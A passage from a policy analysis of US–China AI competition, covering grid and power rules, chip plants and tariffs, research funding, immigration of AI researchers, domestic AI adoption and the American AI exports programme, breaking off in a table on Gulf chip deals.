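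China uses some of its extra electricity to make up for weak chips. The building due in 2028 at Huawei's Horinger site will need 3.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent of computing power. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip before cooling.

The earlier formula also implies that a power shortage would shorten the American lead by only about one month if the United States had 80 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 100 and compute fell in proportion. The loss would be larger if scarce power kept slowing growth year after year. A shortage would more immediately limit how many people and companies could use American models, since losing a fifth of compute would reduce the number of requests those models could serve by roughly the same share.

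### Federal measures on electricity

The federal government has mainly tried to change the rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for users above 20 megawatts, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). In December FERC ordered changes at PJM, the country's largest grid operator, whose territory includes northern Virginia.

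Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains the new options for data centres built beside a power station. Suppose a 500-megawatt data centre has a gas plant of the same size next door. Under ordinary service, PJM has to be ready to supply all 500 megawatts from the grid if the plant fails. Under one new option, the data centre can reserve 100 megawatts from the grid and agree never to take more. PJM then needs to strengthen the grid for only a fifth as much demand, but if the plant fails, the data centre must switch off most of its chips or run them from batteries. Another option lets a data centre use spare power while it waits for permanent upgrades.

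Grids are built for a few hours of extreme demand, so they could supply many more data centres if these used less power during those hours. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American system could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25 per cent over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. That is more than the growth expected by 2030. But the estimate does not account for bottlenecks on particular lines, and companies dislike leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expects data centres that accept limits on their consumption to get power sooner.

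On 18 June 2026 FERC told all the regional grid operators it regulates to either show that their rules for large electricity users were adequate or propose new ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). This was less than the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. A year after the energy secretary's request, important rules for the largest grid were still unsettled, so waiting times in general probably won't fall soon.

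These changes cost the Treasury very little, but households may end up paying for new lines and power stations. In PJM's auctions, the price of guaranteeing enough generating capacity rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, partly because of data centres. In March 2026 large technology companies signed the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need, though a pledge is harder to enforce than a utility contract.

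The White House has also tried to speed up permits. In July 2025 it ordered agencies to shorten federal environmental reviews for data centres above 100 megawatts and to offer sites on federal land. The order costs little and could save some projects months or years, but most data centres are on private land and depend on state and local permits. The tax law of July 2025 works against faster building by ending credits years early for most new wind and solar farms, which are usually quicker to build than gas plants.

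### The risk of building too much

American companies may already be investing more than customers will pay for. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They are borrowing to cover the difference, and five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Moody's warned in July that such plans could "threaten credit quality", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026), but the agency considers most of the companies' finances very strong for now.

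So far, there is demand for much of the new capacity. Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value in one day in July after reporting its fastest cloud growth in four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Meta's shares fell almost 8 per cent the same day, after it forecast weak sales and made large spending commitments.

A fall in share prices could hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chinese developers depend more on selling shares. Rhodium valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax have already dropped to about a tenth of their peaks.

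State funding can also lead to overbuilding. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) described a glut of Chinese AI data centres, many far from the technology companies that might use them. But overbuilding can still leave a country with a strong industry. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that Beijing used the same kind of state investment to build up its solar panel and electric vehicle industries.

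For the US government, the grid is a safer use of public money than data centres, which companies are already willing to finance. Unused chips soon lose much of their value as newer ones replace them. A substation lasts for decades, and a factory or a town can use it if the data centre it was built for never opens.

### Chip plants in the United States

American chip plants would do little to widen the US lead over China in normal times, because TSMC already makes American designs in Taiwan. They are mainly useful as insurance against a war or blockade that cuts off Taiwan's output. A company gets only part of that benefit but pays the full extra cost. In 2025 Lisa Su of AMD put that cost at 5 to 20 per cent for chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona.

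TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It has since raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion. The plant produced its first wafer of logic dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. A second plant, which will use the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, is due to start production in 2027. Most of the dies have to go to Taiwan for packaging until companies finish advanced packaging plants in the United States. The packaging company Amkor plans to open one in Arizona in 2028, and SK Hynix plans to start packaging high-bandwidth memory in Indiana the same year. The United States therefore can't make complete leading AI chips in large numbers before about 2028.

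The US government has used subsidies and tariffs to bring chip production to the United States. A tax credit covers 35 per cent of the investment in a plant, or $7 billion for one costing $20 billion, but companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* recommends extending the credit through 2030. One objection is that the government would also pay for plants that companies would have built anyway.

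The 25 per cent tariff of January 2026 covers only some advanced chips and exempts those for American data centres. The administration has threatened a broader tariff, which could slow the boom in data-centre construction. Chips can make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre. If they make up half, and suppliers pass on the whole of a broader tariff at the same rate, a data centre would cost 12.5 per cent more and the same budget would build 11 per cent fewer. The tariff would apply at once, but new chip plants would take years to replace the imports.

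ITIF estimates that a blanket 25 per cent tariff on imported chips would reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in its first year and 0.6 in its tenth. ITIF assumes that prices of computers and similar goods would rise by almost as much as the tariff, which seems too high, since chips are only part of what those goods cost. But it counts only $48 billion of imported chips, apparently leaving out those that arrive inside finished servers, as many AI chips do.

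### Public research

The US government spends little on research compared with the AI companies. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing, has a budget of $8.75 billion for 2026. Amazon plans to spend that much every two weeks. The administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by 57 per cent, to $3.9 billion, but Congress cut it by only about 3 per cent. Universities still had reason to delay projects, because the administration had also cancelled more than a thousand existing grants.

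Chan argues that public money should pay for long-term work with no immediate commercial use. University researchers lack the compute for much of it, and companies now publish less of their own best research. In 2023, an official task force proposed a shared National AI Research Resource, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, enough to buy 7,000 to 17,000 leading chips annually at the prices quoted earlier if it paid for nothing else. The foundation has run a small pilot since 2024, so expanding it could help researchers within a year or two. Universities still couldn't train frontier models, but they could test new methods at a moderate scale and check companies' claims.

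President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform for research in fields such as fusion and materials. The laboratories already have much of the equipment, so this could produce results sooner than a new institution would. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, and if Congress cuts other research, better AI tools won't replace the experiments that supply their data.

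Sullivan's proposal to return research funding to its 1960s highs is much larger. Federal spending on research and development peaked at about 1.9 per cent of GDP in 1964 and has recently been around 0.7 per cent. Making up the difference would cost well over $300 billion a year. Much of the 1960s money went to defence and the Moon programme. The economic benefits of basic research can take a decade or more to appear.

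Universities usually publish their results, so Chinese developers can use them too. Public research is therefore better at helping Americans get a capability sooner than at widening their lead over China. It would widen the lead only if American companies could turn the results into products faster than Chinese ones, which takes compute and engineers trained in the same university laboratories.

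## Attracting and keeping AI researchers

Many of those engineers come from abroad. According to Jensen, foreign-born students make up over 57 per cent of American doctoral candidates in computer science and mathematics, and 46 per cent of master's candidates. Jensen puts immigration first among five things Washington should fix to stay ahead of China. Unlike data centres, researchers can leave when visa rules change, or choose not to come. If enough of them do, policy could destroy this American advantage more easily than any other.

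### How many have left

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked where named researchers worked instead of asking people about their plans. They started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China, a rough sign of origin, and were doing research at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

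That is a loss of a little over 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the United States would keep about four-fifths of such a group for a decade. The sample is small, so the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 per cent. The study also came too early to capture most effects of the visa changes of 2025 and 2026. The few who left have been unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

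Higher pay is one reason for AI researchers to stay in the United States. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower prices, the American salaries are still around twice as high.

The bigger change is among people who never moved to America. The Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank, sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and again in 2022:

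| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| First degree in China, working at American institutions | 16% | 16% |

The last row combines Sheehan and Zhuang's figures with one from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which reports that 38 per cent of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Researchers from China working in America therefore made up the same share of the whole sample in both years. But 56 per cent of the sampled authors from China were at American institutions in 2019 and only about a third in 2022, because most of the additional Chinese researchers stayed in China. American policy is only one possible cause. The pandemic closed borders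 between 2019 and 2022, and Chinese companies began to offer frontier work that had hardly existed in China a few years earlier.

### Arrivals in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year alone. About half of the total drop therefore came in the last year. More of them still arrive than leave, according to Fortune (2026).

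Student numbers show where the losses are. The figures below, which cover all subjects, come from Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* and Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall*:

| International students in the US | 2025–26 academic year | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All students | −2.7% | −9% (survey of about 800 colleges) |
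| New students | −17.7% | −15% (same survey) |
| Master's students | −22.4% | −15% (federal visa records) |
| Doctoral students | +3.1% | +6% (federal visa records) |

The last row can hide a recent fall in admissions of doctoral students, who matter most for AI research, because it counts everyone who started in the past five or six years. A 15 per cent cut in one year's intake would lower that total by only about 3 per cent at first. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that 55 research universities admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and that international applications fell by 21 per cent. They also describe students who had to finish later because agencies cancelled their grants, which would temporarily raise the total. Miller and Smith work for the universities'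 association, which lobbies for research funding.

The loss of master's students is harder to value because Good Authority found good data on stay rates only for PhD graduates. In older figures from Good Authority, master's students made up 79 per cent of foreign AI graduates and PhDs made up 5 per cent.

The number of Chinese undergraduates in America almost halved, from 148,000 in 2019–20 to 75,000 in 2025–26, according to 虎嗅网's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). The number of Chinese graduate students fell by only 17 per cent, to 114,000. The undergraduate decline will affect doctoral programmes later, since some of the students who no longer come would have gone on to American doctorates.

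### The H-1B fees

Most foreign graduates who take a job at an American company need an H-1B visa, which lasts three years and is usually renewable once. New visas for company employees are capped at about 85,000 a year, but universities are exempt from the cap. On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions, mainly for workers still abroad. Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2026) explains that the fee generally did not apply to people already in the country who switched from another visa. Employers could therefore avoid the fee when hiring most graduates of American universities, but not when hiring directly from Beijing or Toronto.

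A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee on 8 June 2026, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to let the government keep collecting it during the appeal. Trump has since extended the fee to September 2027, but it was still blocked on 4 December, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). The outcome is uncertain because another federal judge had upheld the fee in December 2025, as the Center for Immigration Studies' *Court Rejects Chamber of Commerce’s Bid to Bar $100K H-1B Entry Bar* recounts. Brown Immigration Law expects the appeal to continue into 2027.

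A second fee could affect AI companies more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for people with American advanced degrees. That is about a tenth of what a junior researcher at OpenAI earns in three years, and OpenAI would probably pay it. For a start-up hiring an engineer at $120,000 a year, the fee is more than a quarter of three years' pay.

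The administration says its changes favour the most skilled workers. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* reports that it credits the first fee with a 92 per cent fall in registrations by the largest outsourcing firms. The visa lottery now also gives four entries to a job at the highest of four wage levels and one entry to a job at the lowest. Both changes should help the leading AI companies, which pay well. They do less for new graduates at small companies and nothing to bring foreign students to America.

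### Rules for students

Since 2020, Proclamation 10043 has also barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers who studied or worked at Chinese institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian research for its armed forces. 虎嗅网 reports that consulates have refused students from Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, among others. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively" revoke visas, including those of Chinese students in critical fields. But in August, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Applicants considering a five-year doctorate have little reason to rely on either statement.

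The United States issued 40,034 visas to Chinese students between May and August 2025, down 34 per cent from 61,075 a year earlier, according to *Indian students hit hardest US visas fall 62 percent, twice than China* (2026). Visas for Indian students, whom the proclamation does not target, fell by 62 per cent, so rules aimed at China can't explain most of the overall decline.

Other proposals concern international students' work after graduation. The Optional Practical Training programme (OPT) lets them work for up to three years without an H-1B. Alonso (2026), in *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, reports on a plan to charge $70,000 for each participant, and the charge could reach $100,000 according to Higher Ed Dive. In a survey that Andrews and Shaffer cite, 54 per cent of international students said they would not have enrolled without OPT. They were answering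 a hypothetical question, so the real effect on enrolment could be much smaller.

Courts have blocked some of the new rules. On 16 November 2026 a judge set aside a general four-year limit on student stays, which would have forced most doctoral students to apply for an extension before they finished. The next day another judge suspended new limits on internships during a degree, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026).

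### China's recruitment

China has tried to attract researchers for decades, often by offering grants, laboratories and housing. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without a job offer from a Chinese employer. The visa could help former Chinese citizens who took American nationality and now need a visa because China does not recognise dual citizenship. It does little to bring home Chinese citizens, who don't need one.

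American funding cuts may be a stronger recruiting tool for China. AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* (2026) reports that China tried to recruit the Nobel laureate Ardem Patapoutian after Washington froze one of his research grants. Patapoutian is a biologist, though, and attempts to recruit famous people show China's ambitions more than its success. The ten departures in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample are better evidence of how well recruitment works, and they suggest that until 2025 few established AI researchers accepted such offers.

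### Espionage and the cost of exclusion

Supporters of tighter limits worry that some Chinese researchers will steal secrets, that others will take know-how home legally, and that Beijing can pressure those with relatives in China. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and computing systems while he worked with Chinese firms. But prosecutors have also accused innocent people. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, included a case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that prosecutors later dropped. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the prominent indictments from those years collapsed. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 per cent of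 university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

The public evidence that Chinese officials put pressure on relatives mostly concerns dissent. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that almost a third of the mainland Chinese students it interviewed abroad said officials had harassed their families to stop the students criticising the government. Amnesty interviewed few students, but their accounts make it believable that Beijing could use the same method to obtain technology.

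Know-how is hard to protect because researchers who change jobs remember which experiments failed. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that such knowledge could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Researchers also move in both directions. Even a developer that learned a rival's method on the day the rival released its model would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

Critics of the security case usually reply that a researcher whom America turns away will work for China instead. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led China's missile programme after the United States accused him of communism and deported him in 1955. More systematic evidence comes from the economist Britta Glennon, who found that American multinationals short of H-1B visas hired more people abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China. Her study covers skilled workers generally and doesn't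 show what individual applicants did after a refusal.

Chinese laboratories also depend less on American training than either side sometimes assumes. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Excluding Chinese students would not have prevented DeepSeek's rise, and admitting more of them might have brought some of its researchers to American companies, where nearly nine in ten of their predecessors stayed.

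A ban on chip sales reduces China's computing power, but excluding a researcher reduces the talent available to the United States and may increase China's, so the security gain has to be large to justify it. The gain usually isn't large for students who work on methods that their universities will publish anyway. It can be larger for someone with access to a frontier model's parameters, which one person could copy in a day.

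### Competing proposals

One way to act on that difference is to vet people by project instead of by nationality. A university would not vet people for openly published work, while an AI company would check everyone with access to its parameters or chip designs, including Americans, and watch for unusual copying. Background checks take time, and officials would have to decide which projects are sensitive. But this approach would also have covered Ding, who already worked at Google, and it would avoid shutting out a company's whole foreign staff, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did.

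Green cards for advanced graduates would remove much of the uncertainty. The United States issues roughly 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for family members, and normally limits each country to 7 per cent, so Indian and Chinese applicants wait for years. The Keep STEM Talent Act would exempt people with advanced American degrees in science and technology from these limits. Most Chinese AI researchers with American doctorates already stay, so the larger benefit would probably be attracting others. Congress would have to pass the bill, and the law firm Masuda, Funai, Eifert & Mitchell's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) expects major immigration laws to remain difficult to pass even with Democrats in control.

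The government could create a faster route for AI specialists without a new law. The Labor Department keeps a list of shortage occupations, Schedule A, that are exempt from the usual test of whether a qualified American is available. The list now mainly covers nurses and physical therapists, and the department could add AI research. Instead, on 17 November 2026 it proposed abolishing the list. Under the same proposal, an employer that had laid off people in a similar job at the same site could not sponsor a foreign worker there for two years. This would affect technology companies that cut some teams while expanding their AI research.

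Training more Americans raises fewer security concerns but takes longer. A 15-year-old who benefits from better mathematics teaching in 2027 might finish a doctorate around 2040. The number of computer science students is also falling. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes have lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent.

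For doctorates, however, the immediate shortage is of funded places. Domestic applications rose by 3 per cent for autumn 2026, according to Miller and Smith, but universities admitted fewer Americans and foreigners because they could not count on federal grants. Funding more places would produce researchers much sooner than reforming schools and would not require a change in immigration law.

### If AI does more of the research

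The value of all these proposals depends on how much of a researcher's work AI takes over. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured skill at designing them and drawing conclusions. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

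AI has done worse at producing new research from start to finish. In Epoch AI's October test, described earlier, neither model came close to matching a training method humans had invented. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

Suppose researchers spend 60 per cent of their time writing code and running experiments, and the rest deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. If AI took over the coding and experiments, 400 people could do the work of 1,000. A laboratory would then need fewer engineers, but each person with good ideas would be worth more, provided the laboratory had enough compute to test those ideas. If AI also supplied the ideas, compute would become the main limit and hiring more people would add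 little. That would favour the United States, whose lead in compute is much larger than its lead in talent.

The 2026 results are closer to the first case, but the gap may close quickly, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A school reform that produces researchers in 2040 is therefore unlikely to do much for AI leadership, whatever its other benefits. Keeping the people who can invent new methods is more urgent. As research teams shrink, each remaining member may also know more that would be useful to a rival, so a single departure or theft could do more damage.

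## Putting AI to use at home and selling it abroad

A country with excellent researchers and models can still gain little from AI if few of its businesses use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers have risen mainly by spreading new technologies through their economies rather than by inventing them first. If Ding is right, the United States could lose the long-term economic contest even if it keeps its lead in models.

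### Adoption and the rise of great powers

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee to give more weight to "diffusion capacity", a country's ability to spread an innovation among ordinary producers. The argument applies mainly to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can improve work in almost every industry once firms reorganise around them.

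Suppose one country's AI raises productivity by 12 per cent, but only in the fifth of its economy that uses it. The total gain is 2.4 per cent. A rival whose slightly worse AI raises productivity by 10 per cent in half its economy gains 5 per cent.

One of Ding's main historical examples is the United States between 1870 and 1914. American scientists were not at the frontier then, and Ding told The Wire China that Britain and Germany led in new fields such as chemicals. The American advantage began with machine tools that cut wood and metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable, so workers no longer had to file each one by hand. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars as toolmakers applied solutions from one industry to the next. Engineering colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could run such factories. According to Stanford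 HAI, this "American system" drove the productivity growth that made the country the leading economic power.

The rise of the United States shows that a country can overtake its rivals without leading in science. It is unclear how much of that rise came from adoption, because the country also had abundant minerals and a huge home market. Ding also cites an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

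Ding limits the claim to long-run economic growth and says it applies less to military power, supply chains and prestige. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) extends the idea to armed forces. Electricity strengthened militaries through many uses, such as communications, and indirectly by making arms factories more productive. These effects are slow and general, but an AI model that finds flaws in an enemy's software could matter the day one agency gets it, even if few businesses use AI.

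### Whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity

Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because they needed power lines and new layouts built around many small motors. Firms can use AI through the internet connections and computers they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic have built nearly all of their $105 billion in annualised revenue since 2023. AI agents may also do some of the work of reorganising firms to use AI.

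How much this weakens Ding's argument depends on how long adoption takes compared with the American lead. If a firm needs three years to rebuild its work around AI, a seven-month lead in models hardly affects the result, because the rival's firms will have equally good models long before either country finishes. If the firm needs three months, the country with the better model benefits first. Hospitals and power companies probably need closer to three years, since they have to change records, procedures and legal responsibilities as well as software.

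AI research is the most important exception, because a developer can use a new model for research without waiting for other companies to adopt it. If that speeds up progress enough, invention could matter more than it did with electricity.

### How widely the two countries use AI

In 2023 Ding thought China had a "diffusion deficit". On indicators of innovation from a 2020 global index, China ranked about 14th on average, close to the United States at 12th. On indicators of how well technology spreads, such as links between universities and businesses, China averaged 47th and the United States 27th. Those figures predate ChatGPT and do not measure AI use directly.

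Newer figures are hard to compare because the two countries count different things. The US Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes every two weeks. Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* quotes an estimate by China's industry ministry of adoption among large manufacturers. Microsoft estimates individual use in many countries from activity on its own products, adjusting for people whose use it can't observe. Robot makers report their sales to an international industry federation.

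| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | About 18% of all firms, around the start of 2026 | Over 60% of large manufacturers, expected by the end of 2025 |
| Working-age people using AI, second half of 2025 | 28% | 16% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |

The figures for firms do not show that China is ahead, because large companies everywhere adopt technology sooner than small ones. The results also depend on how the survey question is worded. A few months earlier, the Census Bureau had found only about 10 per cent of firms using AI when it asked about producing goods and services instead of any business function.

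Microsoft's estimate probably understates Chinese use, because many people in China use domestic apps that Microsoft cannot observe. China's official telephone survey of internet use found 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, or about 37 per cent of the population. Neither source measures how much work people do with AI. In the United States, a Gallup survey in late 2025 found that 26 per cent of workers used AI at work at least a few times a week.

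China installed almost nine times as many robots as the United States, but it has roughly 100 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million. Both countries installed about three robots per thousand manufacturing workers. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need little AI. However, China has about two million robots in operation, far more than the United States, and manufacturers could later add AI to them.

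In late 2026, People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported that models in China process over 500 trillion tokens a day. That is about 350,000 tokens per person, far more than people could read, so most of them must come from software calling models automatically. Companies are therefore running AI on a large scale, but the total doesn't measure how much value they get from it.

Government use of AI is even harder to compare, because American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, while much of the Chinese evidence consists of local projects. Froman describes "city brain" pilots in Wuhan that combine traffic cameras and other sensors with autonomous vehicles. Even an impressive pilot is not evidence of how many other cities have adopted the system.

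### AI+ and China's several races

Beijing's main policy for adoption is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Froman attributes these percentages to a five-year plan and describes them as shares of key economic sectors, which makes them sound more precise than they are. The policy leaves considerable room to decide what counts as adoption, and local officials have reason to define it broadly.

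Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are competing in several areas at once, including efficiency, adoption, physical uses of AI and chip self-sufficiency, rather than mainly trying to build artificial general intelligence. To improve efficiency, for example, Moonshot built one of its models to store each parameter in four bits, which makes it much cheaper to run. The robot maker Unitree produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

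Chan says American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, though they may struggle to manufacture robots on China's scale. China's strategy is also partly a response to weakness because, according to Chan, limited chips and capital pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency.

The races also depend on one another, because the shortage of chips and data centres that holds back China's research can also hold back its adoption drive. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that on 16 November 2026 DeepSeek, short of both, limited the length of free users' conversations and their daily use, and reserved more capacity for paying customers.

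### American measures at home

The US government can encourage adoption most directly by using AI itself. In August 2025 its central purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get business versions of ChatGPT and Claude at an introductory price of $1 for a year. Congress's auditors had already found that 11 agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. A listed use can be a small trial or a tool for a whole department, so the count is weak evidence of results.

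In December 2025, the Pentagon gave about three million staff access to commercial chatbots through a website, and it reported 1.1 million users within about two months. Much of this use is ordinary office work. Ding warns that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches and units, which depends more on training and new procedures than on access to a website.

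Small firms often have no one who can judge which AI tools are worth buying. Ding recommends public technology centres and advisers who visit businesses. The United States already has a similar network of advisory centres, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which receives about $175 million a year in federal money. The administration proposed ending that funding in its 2026 budget. Expanding the network would cost little compared with a chip plant and would fit the administration's stated goal of faster adoption much better than ending its funding.

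In August 2025, the Labor Department told states that they could spend existing federal workforce money on AI skills training. The guidance made courses easier to fund but provided no new money. Ding thinks support for community colleges may do as much for the country as producing more top experts, because most firms need people who can apply AI competently.

Rules can also help adoption if they give buyers confidence. A hospital has little reason to buy a diagnostic tool if it cannot tell whether the tool works or who is liable for its mistakes. The Food and Drug Administration has authorised over 1,000 medical devices that use AI, which partly addresses this problem. But rules also take time and money to follow, and critics fear that they will help China overtake the United States. Ding dismissed this fear in 2023, but at the time believed that Chinese language models were years behind.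 With a gap of months, a long delay would do more harm, though a rule that applies only to American hospitals need not delay the development of new models.

So far, the public figures on these measures mostly cover accounts, uses and approvals. They don't measure whether offices and firms get more done, which Ding's argument depends on.

### The American AI exports programme

The administration has put more organised effort into adoption abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the American AI stack. The department then invited groups of companies to propose packages (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). A standing group must offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, but a group formed for one foreign deal needs to supply only the parts the customer wants.

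Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that an AI export package normally qualifies as American if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, is of US origin. Foreign companies may take part unless they come from China or have Chinese owners. Each proposal must name a target market and the foreign competition there. Approved groups get faster export licence reviews, help from American diplomats and better access to federal loans.

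Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026. In November the department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The selected groups receive government support but no contract. Applications for groups formed around particular deals opened only on 30 November, so it is too early to judge the programme by its sales.

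In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) fear that the program will take credit for deals companies would have made anyway. They would favour serious customers in countries that could choose either American or Chinese systems, for uses that are costly to move to another supplier later. They admit that this is difficult, because deals that need government help are often bad business and the countries where China competes most strongly are also the ones that want to avoid relying on either side.

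CNAS similarly advises spending public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver. It would also keep controls on chipmaking tools, a form of containment that directly helps American companies compete because it leaves China with fewer complete systems to offer the same customers. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, worries that a programme meant to promote exports could become another approval that companies need. Omaar's employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is affiliated with ITIF, which industry partly funds.

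Other policies are already hindering the programme. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that Commerce announced the 33 groups and the new limits on renting chips abroad on the same day, 16 November. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule requires new licences for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. These include some of the markets where American exporters would most expect Chinese competition. The department can still approve good customers quickly, and the programme's priority reviews may help, but buyers now have another reason to doubt that American supplies will arrive on time.

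Four days later President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). The export programme depends partly on such data centres, because many foreign customers would rather rent American AI than install it themselves.

### Chip deals with the Gulf

The Gulf states have cheap energy and a great deal of money, and Washington has made them its largest experiment in exporting AI chips. The chips have arrived much more slowly than the announcements suggested:

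| Buyer | What governments or companies announced | Progress by the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Hundreds of thousands of chips over five years (May 2025) | Approval for up to 35,000 in 2025, with about 6,000 due to start deployment in late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027 |
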